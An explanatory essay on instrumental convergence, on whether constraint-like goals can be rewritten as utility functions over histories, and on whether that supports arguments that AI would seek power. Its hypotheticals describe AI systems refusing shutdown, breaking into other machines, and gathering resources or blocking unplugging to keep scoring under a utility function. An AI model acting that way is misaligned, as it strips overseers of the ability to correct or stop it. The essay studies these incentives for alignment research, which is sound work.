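# Rewriting non-promotional goals as utility functions over whole histories, and what this does to arguments for power-seeking AI

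## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including power and survival. It is one of the main reasons to worry that a capable AI system might gather resources or resist correction even though nobody gave it a goal that mentions either. The reasoning is easiest to follow for an agent that wants as much as possible of something, such as paperclips or digits of pi. Philosophers and alignment researchers disagree about whether it also applies to agents with other kinds of goals. Much of the disagreement is about whether any goal can be rewritten as the maximization of some quantity, and how much of the argument still holds after such a rewrite.

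Suppose an operator asks an AI system to shut down. The system correctly predicts that three other systems are about to ignore the same request from their own operators, and that it could probably repair them if it ran for another hour. If its goal is to maximize obedience to shutdown requests, it has a reason to stay on and get into other people's machines, because disobeying once would probably lead to three acts of obedience. If its goal is just to obey such requests itself, it shuts down and leaves the other three systems unrepaired.

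### Promotional and non-promotional goals

A promotional goal is to make some result more likely or more complete, no matter who or what brings it about. Wanting as much obedience as possible is an example. An agent that wants to obey has a non-promotional goal, which is a goal of honoring a value, keeping a constraint or doing a certain act oneself, rather than producing as much of something as possible. These varieties of non-promotional goal behave somewhat differently, so each needs its own example.

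*Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit 2000) illustrates honoring a value with two pacifists who care only about non-violence. One honors it, refusing to be violent even if this leaves more violence in the world. The other promotes it and would fight a war to end all wars. Pettit's historical examples are the Quakers and Bertrand Russell, who both opposed the First World War but disagreed over the Second. Both pacifists hold the same value, so knowing what an agent values does not settle whether its goal is promotional. Watching the agent in ordinary conditions does not settle it either, because the two pacifists mostly do the same things in those conditions. An AI that has obeyed every shutdown request so far could have either of the goals in the opening example.

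In a note, Pettit distinguishes between asking an agent to honor a value over its life as a whole and asking it, more strictly, to honor the value at every moment, even if it then honors the value less over its life. The shutdown goal in the opening example has to be of the strict kind. An AI that tried to maximize its obedience over its lifetime might refuse today's shutdown request so that it could stay on and obey twenty later requests.

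A constraint is a rule against doing a certain kind of act, even when doing it once would prevent more acts of that kind. *Consequentializing*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on restating moral theories in terms of outcomes, gives the example of Abe, who could break his own promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. According to common sense, it would be wrong for him to do so. Two broken promises are presumably worse than one, other things being equal, so Abe's constraint cannot be an aim to minimize broken promises.

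AI developers write rules of this form too. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026 version), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, lists a few hard constraints that restrict what Claude does and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must never assist in a bioweapons attack, but the constraint does not require it always to act to prevent one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude should therefore not undermine appropriate human oversight even if doing so would prevent another actor from carrying out a much more dangerous attack, and accepts this uncomfortable consequence for the sake of predictability. It also notes that Claude can always satisfy all the constraints by refusing to act. This matters for arguments about power-seeking because an agent that can keep its constraints by doing nothing needs no resources to keep them.

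The remaining variety is wanting to do an act oneself, as when someone goes running because they feel like running. *Non-Consequentialism Demystified* (Nye, Plunkett and Ku, 2015) calls this motive act-directed, because it is simply a motive to do something, and contrasts it with state-directed motives, which aim to bring about some state of affairs. The runner does not ordinarily aim to bring about a world that contains their running. Someone whose pay depended on logged running time might, and would then have a reason to buy better shoes or bribe the timekeeper. The philosopher Douglas Portmore disagrees. He holds that every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, so one can run in order to bring it about that one runs. Nye and colleagues find that a bizarre description of most running. If Portmore were right about action in general, the runner's goal would look much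 more like a promotional one, aimed at a state of affairs that concerns only the runner.

### States, histories, policies and expected utility

A state is the condition of the world at one moment. A history is the full sequence of what happens from start to finish. Two histories can end in the same state. For example, all four machines could be off at midnight whether the AI shut down when its operator asked or held out for an hour first. A goal that concerns only the state at midnight can't distinguish between these histories, but the goal of obeying can, and so can Abe's constraint, because Abe cares partly about how things came about.

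A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history. "Shut down whenever the operator asks, whatever has happened before" is only part of a policy, because a full policy would also specify what the agent does when nobody asks.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which may be states or whole histories. An agent rarely knows which outcome an act will lead to, so for each act it multiplies the number assigned to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. If the AI whose goal is as much obedience as possible counts one point for every shutdown request that any of the four systems obeys, shutting down yields 1 for certain. Staying on yields 3 if the repair works and 0 if it fails. With an 80 percent chance of success,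 the expected utility of staying on is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, so the AI stays on. It would stay on at any chance of success above one in three.

Nye and colleagues argue that using expected utility doesn't commit anyone to the view that all goals are promotional, although calculations like this can suggest that it does. Decision theory specifies how an agent should act on its aims given its expectations, and apart from habits of labeling, they find nothing in the framework that requires the aims to be directed at states. That seems right, so both sides can use the same mathematics.

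### Bostrom's thesis and its hidden link

The best-known statement of instrumental convergence is in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many different final goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, it can often make success more likely by being around later to act. It therefore has a reason now to ensure that it survives, even if it places no value on its own survival.

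The thesis is attractive because one needs to know so little to use it. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict some of its instrumental goals, provided that the agent is minimally rational about means. Bostrom's sentence combines two claims, that certain means would help agents achieve their goals and that agents will pursue those means. Thorstad (2026) separates the two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

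Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep using resources. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again, and it may never stop if nothing else competes for its attention. This is because the goal is promotional, and the agent can always raise the probability of success a little. An agent that keeps a constraint is not trying to raise a probability in this way. Bostrom mentions such goals in passing. An agent might adopt honoring its earlier commitments as a final goal so that others can trust it, and a superintelligence without rivals might have a final value that requires it to abstain from developing some technology. He treats these cases as qualifications and does not discuss how many goals are like them.

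The step that such goals put under pressure is hard to see in Bostrom's prose. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, brings it out by restating the argument, for the case of resources, as two premises and a conclusion. In slightly shortened form:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if, and only if, doing so promotes one of its goals.
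2. Almost whatever the agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, the agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Premise 2 is about what resources are good for. Premise 1, that instrumental reasons come from promoting goals, connects this to what the agent has reason to do. In Sharadin's example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to open an umbrella if it will keep the rain off, but no such reason if it is full of holes. Nearly everyone accepts the principle, including Sharadin, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with it for goals like staying dry. The argument needs only half of premise 1, the claim that promoting a goal is enough to give the agent a reason.

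### The objection, the reply and the counter-reply

The objection is that this argument does not apply to non-promotional goals. In the opening example, the AI's refusal to shut down promotes obedience in the plain sense that it leads to more obedience in the world. But an AI whose goal is to obey has no reason to refuse, so the half of premise 1 that the argument needs is false for this agent. If we instead reserve the word "promote" for promotional goals, premise 1 survives but premise 2 fails for this agent. Either way, the argument fails for this agent. Sharadin makes a different objection, disputing premise 2 on the ground that many ordinary goals, such as buying a stick of gum, are no more likely to succeed with vast resources than with moderate ones.

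Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, so, as Sharadin warns, a single exception does not refute it. The objector has to show that non-promotional goals make up a large share of the goals an AI might have, or of the goals it is likely to have. Anthropic's constraints are some evidence that developers want such goals in their systems, though a document about intended conduct is weaker evidence of what a trained model aims at. The objector also has to show that agents with these goals would not seek power. Abe may need the bus fare to keep a promise to turn up, so non-promotional goals do give agents reasons to acquire means, but they do not obviously give agents a reason to acquire more and more. An agent that has constraints alongside ordinary promotional aims may still want power within the limits of those constraints.

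The reply is that the exception is only apparent, because one can rewrite the goal as a utility function over histories. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the AI always acts as its goal requires, and 0 to every other history. Shutting down on request then scores 1 and refusing scores 0, whatever happens to the other three systems. An agent that maximizes the expected value of this function obeys, and it is a maximizer like any other. Moral philosophers make a corresponding move, called consequentializing, when they restate a theory that is not about maximizing results as one that ranks outcomes and requires the act with the best outcome, while keeping the theory's verdicts the same. They do this by counting an act as part of its own outcome, and Portmore has given a general recipe for it.

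For the reply to succeed, the rewriting must be faithful, meaning that it yields the same choice as the original goal in every situation. The rewritten function must also be of a kind to which the convergence argument applies. The existence of a rewriting shows very little by itself, since promotional theories can also be rewritten in non-promotional terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. One keeps the Kantian principle that right acts show proper respect for humanity, and adds the assumption that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximizes that balance. The resulting theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism, but that does not make utilitarians Kantians. Similarly, it is not clear why the obedient AI should count as promoting anything just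 because someone has found a utility function that fits its conduct.

The counter-reply starts from the fact that the same rewriting works for any pattern of behavior, not just obedience. It produces a utility function for an AI that refuses every shutdown request, and for one that obeys only on even-numbered days. So we can't predict anything about what an AI will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function over histories. The formal versions of the convergence argument, above all the theorems of Alexander Turner and colleagues, are about what most utility functions of a given kind favor. According to the counter-reply, once the kind includes functions for every pattern of behavior, those that favor power no longer outnumber the rest, and the theorems no longer support any conclusion about power-seeking.

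That is a mathematical claim, and the counter-reply succeeds only if it holds for the functions that the rewriting uses. Narrowing the set of utility functions again could also undermine the counter-reply. There might be good grounds for expecting real AI systems to care only about states, or to have fairly simple utility functions. The convergence result could then return, though the narrower set might exclude the goals that the rewriting was meant to include. Even if the counter-reply succeeds completely, it does not show that the obedient AI, or any other, is safe. An agent about which the theorems imply nothing may or may not seek power, and a system that refuses every shutdown request has a utility function over histories just as the obedient one does.

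## How a moral constraint becomes a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialism here means the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This definition doesn't specify how to rank outcomes. Utilitarians rank them by pleasure and pain, and egoists by what is good for the agent, but one could also rank them by whether Abe kept his promise. Moral philosophers have used this flexibility to restate theories with moral constraints as consequentialist ones.

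### The recipe

Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* traces the method to Dreier's *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which suggests building the features of an act that a theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. In Portmore's more exact version, from *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), the considerations that determine whether an act is required, permitted or forbidden under the original theory must also determine how outcomes rank.

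A moral constraint can become a ranking of outcomes only if an act's outcome includes more than its effects. If Abe breaks a promise, his friend's disappointment is an effect of his act. The fact that he broke a promise is not an effect in the same sense, but it is part of what the world is like if he breaks it. Dreier calls it a constitutive consequence. For Portmore, an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. Utilitarians have had little use for such a broad notion, because breaking a promise does not in itself change how much pleasure an act produces.

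One can then derive the ranking mechanically from the original theory's verdicts. In every choice, the outcome of each permitted act ranks above the outcome of each forbidden alternative. If the original theory treats one act as morally better than another, the better act's outcome ranks higher by the same degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which acts are right because they accord with God's will, and God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. In the restated theory, one outcome ranks above another if and only if the agent keeps the commandments in the first and violates one of them in the second. Lying is still wrong, but now because the outcome that contains the lie ranks lower. The two theories must agree about every act, provided that the original verdicts can be fitted into a ranking. Campbell Brown has argued that the verdicts of some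 theories cannot.

### What the recipe was for

Portmore claims that the recipe works for every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory. His Deontic Equivalence Thesis, quoted in Sachs's *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* (2008), holds that each such theory has a consequentialist counterpart with exactly the same deontic verdicts in every possible world, meaning the same verdicts about what is required, permitted, forbidden or beyond the call of duty. The rewriting is faithful because the verdicts must match in every possible world. Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011) defends nearly the same claim, called the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. Both mean that each theory has its own counterpart, with its own ranking, rather than that a single consequentialist theory matches all the others.

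Portmore and Dreier wanted the thesis for different reasons. Portmore found the structure of utilitarianism attractive, since it seems odd to forbid someone to bring about the best available outcome. But he thought its verdicts were terrible, since it seems wrong to kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. A consequentialist theory with a more sophisticated ranking could keep the structure without those verdicts. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism* uses the recipe to make room for constraints on promoting the impersonal good. This project doesn't need an exact match, so if copying some verdict would require an absurd ranking, one can give up the verdict.

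Dreier wanted to show that the distinction between consequentialist and other moral theories matters less than people think. He wrote in 1993 that common-sense moralists try to maximize the good as much as anyone does, and in 2011 that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants of each other. Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, similarly argues that if every theory fits the consequentialist description, the distinction between honoring and promoting a value reduces to one between relative and neutral value. On that view, one of Pettit's two pacifists promotes non-violence in general, and the other promotes his own non-violence.

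Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that philosophers often treat these projects as one, although two of the arguments for them have incompatible premises. Portmore's argument assumes that consequentialism has a special appeal that other theories lack, but if Dreier is right, every plausible theory has that appeal. Sachs adds that a non-consequentialist can also accept Portmore's ranking without agreeing that the ranking makes acts right or wrong.

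The philosopher Seth Lazar's more modest use of the recipe comes closest to what alignment theorists need. He takes his non-consequentialist verdicts about cases in which the agent knows all the facts and restates them as a numerical ranking of outcomes. He then applies decision theory to that ranking to work out what the agent should do under uncertainty. This method requires only the numbers, and the ranking does not have to be anyone's reason for acting.

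Defenders of the convergence argument who reply that the obedient AI is just one more maximizer are closer to Dreier. Even if they are right that it is a maximizer, their argument depends on what maximizing the function would give the AI reason to do. That varies a great deal with whose conduct the function covers and at what times.

### One promise against five

Suppose that Abe has promised to drive a friend to the airport this afternoon. If he breaks that promise to repair a van instead, he will prevent five other promises from being broken next week. All six promises are about equally important, and each was made to a different person. In one version, the five later promises were made by five neighbors who share the van, while in the other Abe made all five himself.

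Let B(h, i, t) be the number of promises that person i breaks at time t in history h. Someone who wants to restate Abe's constraint as a ranking of histories could use this quantity in at least three ways:

- Count everyone's breaches: U(h) = −(the sum of B(h, i, t) over all people and all times).
- Count Abe's own breaches over his life: U(h) = −(the sum of B(h, Abe, t) over all times).
- Rank by what Abe does now: U(h) = −B(h, Abe, now).

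Assuming that nobody breaks any other promises, Abe's two options score as follows.

| Ranking | The five later promises are the neighbors' | The five later promises are Abe's |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's breaches | Break: −1. Keep: −5. He breaks it. | Break: −1. Keep: −5. He breaks it. |
| Abe's breaches over his life | Break: −1. Keep: 0. He keeps it. | Break: −1. Keep: −5. He breaks it. |
| What Abe does now | Break: −1. Keep: 0. He keeps it. | Break: −1. Keep: 0. He keeps it. |

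Counting everyone's breaches gets the constraint wrong in both versions of the case, even though it is the most natural way to turn "breaking promises is bad" into a ranking. A harsher penalty does not help, because at 1,000 points a breach, Abe compares one breach (−1,000) with five (−5,000) and still breaks his promise.

Giving extra weight to Abe's promise makes the ranking right for Abe but wrong for his neighbors. Suppose breaking his promise counts as −10 and breaking anyone else's counts as −1. Abe then keeps his promise, because five breaches by his neighbors (−5) are better than one by him (−10). But if one of the neighbors, Bert, could prevent Abe's breach by breaking a promise of his own, then by the same ranking he should, since −1 is better than −10. The constraint forbids this, just as it forbids Abe to break his promise to prevent Bert's breach. Baumann uses a case of this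 kind to show that no set of weights on a single scale will work, because Abe's promise would have to outweigh Bert's and Bert's would also have to outweigh Abe's.

The usual solution is to give each person a separate, agent-relative ranking, in which the order of outcomes depends on who is choosing. The outcome in which Abe keeps his promise and the neighbors break theirs is better relative to Abe, although it may be worse relative to a bystander. Being better relative to Abe is different from being better for Abe. In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton (2020) imagines that a murderer will kill Azra and one other person unless Azra kills an innocent stranger. Killing the stranger would be better for Azra, who would survive, but a consequentialist can still rank it as worse relative to her. The usual justification is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

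Not everyone accepts that a constraint requires a relative ranking. Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have proposed that killing someone to prevent more killings is a different kind of act from, say, killing for revenge. If everyone shared the aim of minimizing killings done to prevent other killings, even when that meant more killings for revenge, a constraint would seem to follow from a single neutral ranking. Hammerton replies with a choice between ensuring that I do not kill for revenge and ensuring that you do not. Under the constraint, I should see to my own conduct first. But neither killing would be done to prevent others, so the shared aim does not favor either option. The reply seems sound for constraints that give priority to the agent's own conduct even in such a choice.

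### Raskolnikov's choice

Making the ranking relative to the agent is enough when the neighbors would commit the five later breaches, but it does not settle what Abe should do if he would commit them himself. Philosophers who accept constraints disagree about this case. In Hammerton's example, a man called Raskolnikov correctly foresees that within days he will give in to homicidal urges and kill several people. He can prevent this only by killing one innocent person now, perhaps because the police would then lock him up. On one view, which Portmore defends in his 2011 book, he should kill the one, since he will kill somebody whatever he does and should at least kill as few people as possible. On the other view, which Kamm and Louise defend, he must not. If Raskolnikov may not kill an innocent person to stop another murderer, it would be strange if he could do so to stop himself. Allowing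 it would put too much emphasis on limiting his own wrongdoing and too little on the person he is about to kill.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore defines such a restriction as a ban on doing an act of some type even to prevent two or more others from each doing a comparable one. Counting one's own violations over a lifetime fits that definition. A stricter constraint, like the AI's goal of obeying each shutdown request, also forbids the act as a way to prevent the agent's own later violations, so it rules out Raskolnikov's killing too.

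For a strict constraint, only the ranking by what Abe does now gives the right answer in both versions of the case. That ranking is time-relative as well as agent-relative. On the day of the airport trip, the worst outcomes are those in which Abe breaks a promise that day, and next week they will be those in which he breaks one then. Louise concludes that describing non-consequentialist theories properly requires both kinds of relativity.

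Promises are a less clear example than killing. If Abe had made all six promises to the same friend, he could probably break one to keep the other five without wronging anyone. Hammerton concludes that the constraint in that case is agent-relative but not time-relative.

The time-relative ranking still involves counting breaches, but only those committed at the moment of choice. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, describes Sylvia, who has promised to do three things now and can keep either her promise to César or her promises to Asha and Beth. Both options violate a flat rule never to break promises, and the rule gives her no reason to prefer either one to breaking all three promises. If she ranks outcomes by her present breaches, she breaks the promise to César. But if the promise to César is due now and the other two are due next week, she keeps the promise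 to César under the same ranking and breaks the other two later. To minimize her breaches over her life, she would instead break the promise to César and keep the other two.

### What the agent has reason to control

The difference between these rankings matters for power because two of them make control over the future valuable. Suppose each of the five neighbors has a 50 percent chance of breaking a promise next week, so Abe expects 2.5 breaches. With authority over their schedules, he could cut each chance to 10 percent and expect 0.5. If he wants as few breaches as possible, whoever commits them, he would break a promise today to get that authority, because it would prevent two breaches on average. Authority over more people would be worth more to him.

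If Abe is minimizing his own breaches over his life and the five promises are his, the arithmetic is the same. But the control that helps him is now control over his own future, so he has reason to want savings, a reliable car and the freedom to act next week. This kind of control is not always power in the ordinary sense. An agent that wants to do as little as possible of something forbidden might give up the ability to do it. For example, Raskolnikov may minimize his killings by committing a murder that puts him in prison.

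If Abe ranks outcomes only by what he does now, the authority is worth nothing to him. He scores −1 if he has to break a promise to get it. If he can get it without breaking one, he scores 0 whether he takes it or not. Likewise, a system that ranks histories only by whether it obeys the present shutdown request gains nothing, by that ranking, from being on tomorrow. It has no reason to seek power for the sake of future obedience, but no reason to refuse power either.

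Hammerton argues that such a ranking is too thin to be the whole of anyone's morality. If Abe could easily do something today that would prevent him from breaking a promise tomorrow, it would be wrong not to bother, but the ranking gives him no reason to do it. One can add the reason by giving a little weight to everything else, for example 1,000 points for each promise that Abe breaks now and 1 point for any other breach by anyone at any time. In the airport case he then compares −1,000 with −5 and keeps his promise, and he would break it only to prevent more than 1,000 others. (For an absolute constraint the weight would have to be infinite, and Schroeder thinks a non-consequentialist could reasonably find such extreme differences in value hard to believe.)

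With this addition, authority over the neighbors is again worth 2 points. Abe will take it, but only if he can do so without breaking a promise. His incentive to take it comes from the concern for promise-keeping in general that was added to the constraint, and restating the constraint alone would not create that incentive.

### A new ranking every moment

The most common worry about the time-relative ranking is that it is really a different ranking at each moment. A commenter whom the post calls Carl made this criticism of the LessWrong post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*. He grants that a utility function can represent a rigid rule against lying by putting infinite weight on lying now. But a moment later, one needs a new utility function that puts infinite weight on lying at that moment. The change is easy to miss because the phrase "my lying now"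 stays the same while the ranking of histories changes. Carl concludes that no stable utility function over world histories can represent such a rule.

Another commenter asked why Abe should drop the old weights, since if he told no lie on Monday, it makes no difference on Tuesday whether he still gives infinite weight to Monday's lies. Someone replied that past weights are harmless, barring time travel and the like, but future weights would permit Abe to lie now to avoid lying later.

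Another proposal was to use one permanent utility function that assigns negative infinity to every history in which the agent ever lies. An agent that can always avoid lying would never lie under this function. But a similar function for killing would not help Raskolnikov, because every history available to him contains a killing and so scores negative infinity. Ordinary uncertainty causes the same problem. If every option carries even a small chance of a later lie, they all have an expected utility of negative infinity, and the function favors none of them.

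A better reply to Carl is that one rule generates all the rankings. The formula −B(h, i, t) stays fixed, and filling in who is choosing and when gives the ranking for a particular choice. Agent-relative rankings already work like this. Abe and Bert rank the same histories differently, but it would be odd to say that they follow different moral rules. Derek Parfit thought that "I" and "now" deserve the same treatment in ethics, because a person deciding what to do is asking, "What should I do now?" Hammerton doubts that the analogy proves much, since it would seem to extend to "here", and hardly anyone thinks that the ranking of outcomes should depend on where the agent is standing. But the reply relies only on a weaker claim than Parfit's, that a rule can mention the present without becoming a new rule every second.

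*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* goes further and argues that moral theories incorporate constraints by assessing states of affairs in a first-personal guise, so value can remain the same for everyone.

The reply shows that the rankings have a simple common source, so the restated constraint is not an arbitrary list, but Abe's rankings can still conflict with one another. Suppose the ranking deducts 1,000 points for a present breach and 1 for any other, and Abe learns on Monday that he will face the airport choice on Tuesday. By Tuesday's ranking, he should keep the promise. By Monday's ranking, he should break it on Tuesday, because that breach loses only 1 point and prevents five others. If he could hide his car keys on Monday so that he could not drive on Tuesday and would repair the van instead, he would gain 4 points by Monday's ranking. By contrast, *Why is the impact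 penalty time-inconsistent?*, a post about penalizing AI systems for their impact on the world, notes that an agent has no interest in constraining its own future actions if its reward function stays fixed and does not depend on which actions are open to it.

Whether hiding the keys is open to Abe depends on what counts as breaking the promise and when the breach occurs. Hammerton considers someone who sets up a program that will later steal money and that nobody can switch off. Plausibly, this person does wrong when setting up the program, not when the money disappears. If hiding the keys likewise breaks the promise as soon as Abe does it, he would lose 1,000 points on Monday, so he leaves the keys where they are.

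## How any policy becomes a utility function over histories

Each of Abe's rankings started from something he cared about, and the hard part was deciding whose broken promises to count and when. We can skip that step by starting from the agent's behavior. If we know what an agent would do after every possible history, we can write down a utility function that it maximizes, even if it has no moral views and nothing we would ordinarily call a goal. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives such a function in one line. Shah, an alignment researcher, was arguing that an AI doesn't necessarily pursue goals just because it maximizes some expected utility.

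### Shah's function

Let h be the history so far, including both what the agent has observed and what it has done, and let a be its next action. Shah defines:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets this score at every step, and its utility for a whole history is the total.

Suppose an operator asks an AI system to pause for a minute at nine o'clock and again at ten. Each time, the system either obeys or refuses. Under an obedient policy, it obeys both times. Under a contrary policy, it refuses at nine, and at ten it does the opposite of whatever it did at nine. Each policy has its own utility function, which scores the four possible histories as follows.

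| What the system does | Function for the obedient policy | Function for the contrary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys, then obeys | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Obeys, then refuses | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Refuses, then obeys | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Refuses, then refuses | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Each step scores at most 1, so two steps total at most 2. The system reaches 2 only by doing what the policy prescribes both times. If the operator tosses a coin at ten to decide whether to make the second request, the policy specifies what to do either way, and following it still scores 1. So one can write the function without knowing any probabilities.

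The policy can be arbitrarily strange. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose response to each history was generated at random. Each maximizes expected utility under a utility function of this form.

### Where the idea came from

Shah credits the construction to a footnote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). They proposed using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then training an agent to maximize the rewards the model gives. They hoped that the right rewards could eliminate a whole class of problems, including agents' incentives to prevent people from switching them off, to disable monitoring, or to create other agents to help them.

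To justify that hope, they first had to show that suitable rewards exist. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all of these problems. Now reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. Provided that H is not empty, Leike and colleagues argue, any agent that is optimal under this reward function will stay in H with probability 1. (Strictly, the agent also needs some policy that keeps it in H whatever happens. If H contained only histories in which a coin lands heads, no reward could keep the agent there.)

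They acknowledged that this establishes little. In practice, the reward model must be large enough to represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and apply it correctly to new cases, and the trained agent must behave enough like H. But the existence proof is already a problem for the view that maximizing as such leads to power-seeking, because it describes a maximizer with no incentive to resist being switched off.

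Daniel Dewey published a version of this construction years before Shah. It assigns a history utility 1 if every action in it matches what the agent would have done, and 0 otherwise.

### When departing from the policy pays

A co-author of the reward-modeling paper commented on Shah's post that the two constructions differ slightly. Under Shah's function, an agent that departs from its policy can earn points again at the next step. This does no harm in the pause example, because every history has two steps. If a shutdown ends the history, however, an agent may be able to earn more by departing from its policy early.

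Suppose the policy is to shut down whenever the operator asks and otherwise to keep working. Each hour is one step, and the utility function gives 1 for a step that follows the policy and 0 for a step that doesn't. The operator asks at noon. If the system shuts down, it scores 1 and there are no more steps. If it refuses, it scores 0 at noon, then 1 for working at one, 1 for working at two and 1 for shutting down when the operator asks again at three, for a total of 3. So the function gives refusing a higher score than obeying, even though it was built from an obedient policy, because a system that stays on can collect points for following the policy later.

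The commenter corrected this by giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy. Following the policy then earns 1 and keeps the later points available, while departing earns 0 and forfeits them. Shah accepted the correction. He had assumed that histories never end, and he thought either version would work in that case.

If a fault makes the system refuse a request to shut down at noon, the corrected function scores everything it does afterwards as 0. The function therefore gives it no reason to shut down at three, although an AI whose goal is to obey each request clearly has one. Penalties solve both problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a paper on what happens when agents optimize imperfect rewards, proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The proof assigns 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other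 action. Staying on then adds nothing to the score, and each further refusal still lowers the score by 1.

| Function | Shuts down at noon | Refuses at noon, shuts down at three | Refuses at noon and at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's original | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Zero after the first departure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for each departure | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is about policies that depend only on the current state, but one can treat the whole history so far as the state. If the policy always prescribes exactly one action, it is the only optimal policy under the penalty function. If the policy involves chance, other policies can also be optimal. For example, if the policy is to toss a coin each morning to choose between two routes to work, an agent that follows it scores 0, but so does an agent that always takes the same one of the two routes.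 The function records which actions the policy rules out, but not the probabilities of the actions it allows.

### A function for each kind of goal

Penalties work better than points for non-promotional goals in general, because such a goal often permits many different acts. A full policy picks one act after each history, whereas a constraint typically rules out a few and leaves the rest open. The function should leave them open too. For each of the three kinds of goal, one can write a score u(h, a) for a single step and add up the scores over the history:

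- Honoring a value: u(h, a) = −1 if a is violent and the agent could have acted non-violently after h, and 0 otherwise.
- Keeping a constraint: u(h, a) = −1 if a breaks the constraint and some other available act would not have broken it, and 0 otherwise.
- Doing an act oneself: u(h, a) = −1 if the agent feels like running after h, is free to run and does something else, and 0 otherwise.

Pettit's pacifist who honors non-violence gets a utility of −1 for fighting and 0 for refusing. The function doesn't count other people's violence, so these values stay the same even if fighting would shorten a war.

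The condition about other available acts makes no difference for Anthropic's constraint against assisting in a bioweapons attack, since Claude can always refuse. Almost everything Claude might do scores 0, including doing nothing. The condition does matter for Abe. Suppose that keeping his promise today leaves the van broken, so that he can't avoid breaking five promises of his own next week. Under this function he loses no points for those five, since he will have no way to keep them when they fall due, but he would lose a point for breaking today's promise. He therefore keeps today's promise, as a strict constraint requires, even though the function adds up scores over his whole life. Under the function that counts all his broken promises, he would break it.

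Giving points for good conduct would change these goals. Suppose we gave an AI 1 point for every day on which it assists in no attack, instead of subtracting 1 for assisting. Both functions rank keeping the constraint above breaking it on any given day. But under the points version, the AI can earn 1,000 points by staying on for 1,000 days, and only 1 if it shuts down tomorrow. This gives it a reason to resist shutdown that it didn't have under the constraint. Similarly, if the runner gets a point for each run, she has a reason to arrange her life so that she can run as often, and for as many years, as possible. Under the penalty version, she loses nothing by feeling like a run less often, or by dying at 70 rather than 90.

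### The twitching robot

The same distinction came up in the comments on Shah's post. One commenter objected that the twitching robot could still be a threat. If it were trying to maximize its probability of twitching in the future, it might try to control resources, because a broken robot cannot twitch.

Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat, but said his robot was not trying to do that. He had defined it without a utility function and only afterwards described it as maximizing one. At another reader's suggestion, he proposed imagining a random number generator wired to motor controls, which certainly would not seek resources.

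The commenter and Shah had different functions in mind:

- Twitching at each point: P(h) = −(the number of steps in h at which the robot does something other than twitch).
- The amount of twitching: T(h) = the number of twitches in h.

Suppose the robot twitches once a minute and its battery will last 100 minutes. If it spent the first ten minutes plugging itself in, without twitching, it would run for 1,000 minutes in all. T assigns 990 to plugging itself in and 100 to twitching until the battery dies, while P assigns them −10 and 0. A robot that maximizes T also has a use for spare parts, a second power supply and a way to stop people from unplugging it, but a robot that maximizes P would not skip a twitch to get any of them.

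Another commenter offered a third function, which does count twitches but gives each one a third of the weight of the one before:

W(h) = the sum over all steps t of (1/3)^t × (1 if the robot twitches at step t, and 0 otherwise).

A twitch at the first step is worth 1, and all the later ones together are worth at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, which adds up to 1/2. The same holds at every later step, so the next twitch is always worth more than all the twitches after it combined. The robot therefore twitches now and lets its battery run down, even though later twitches also have some value.

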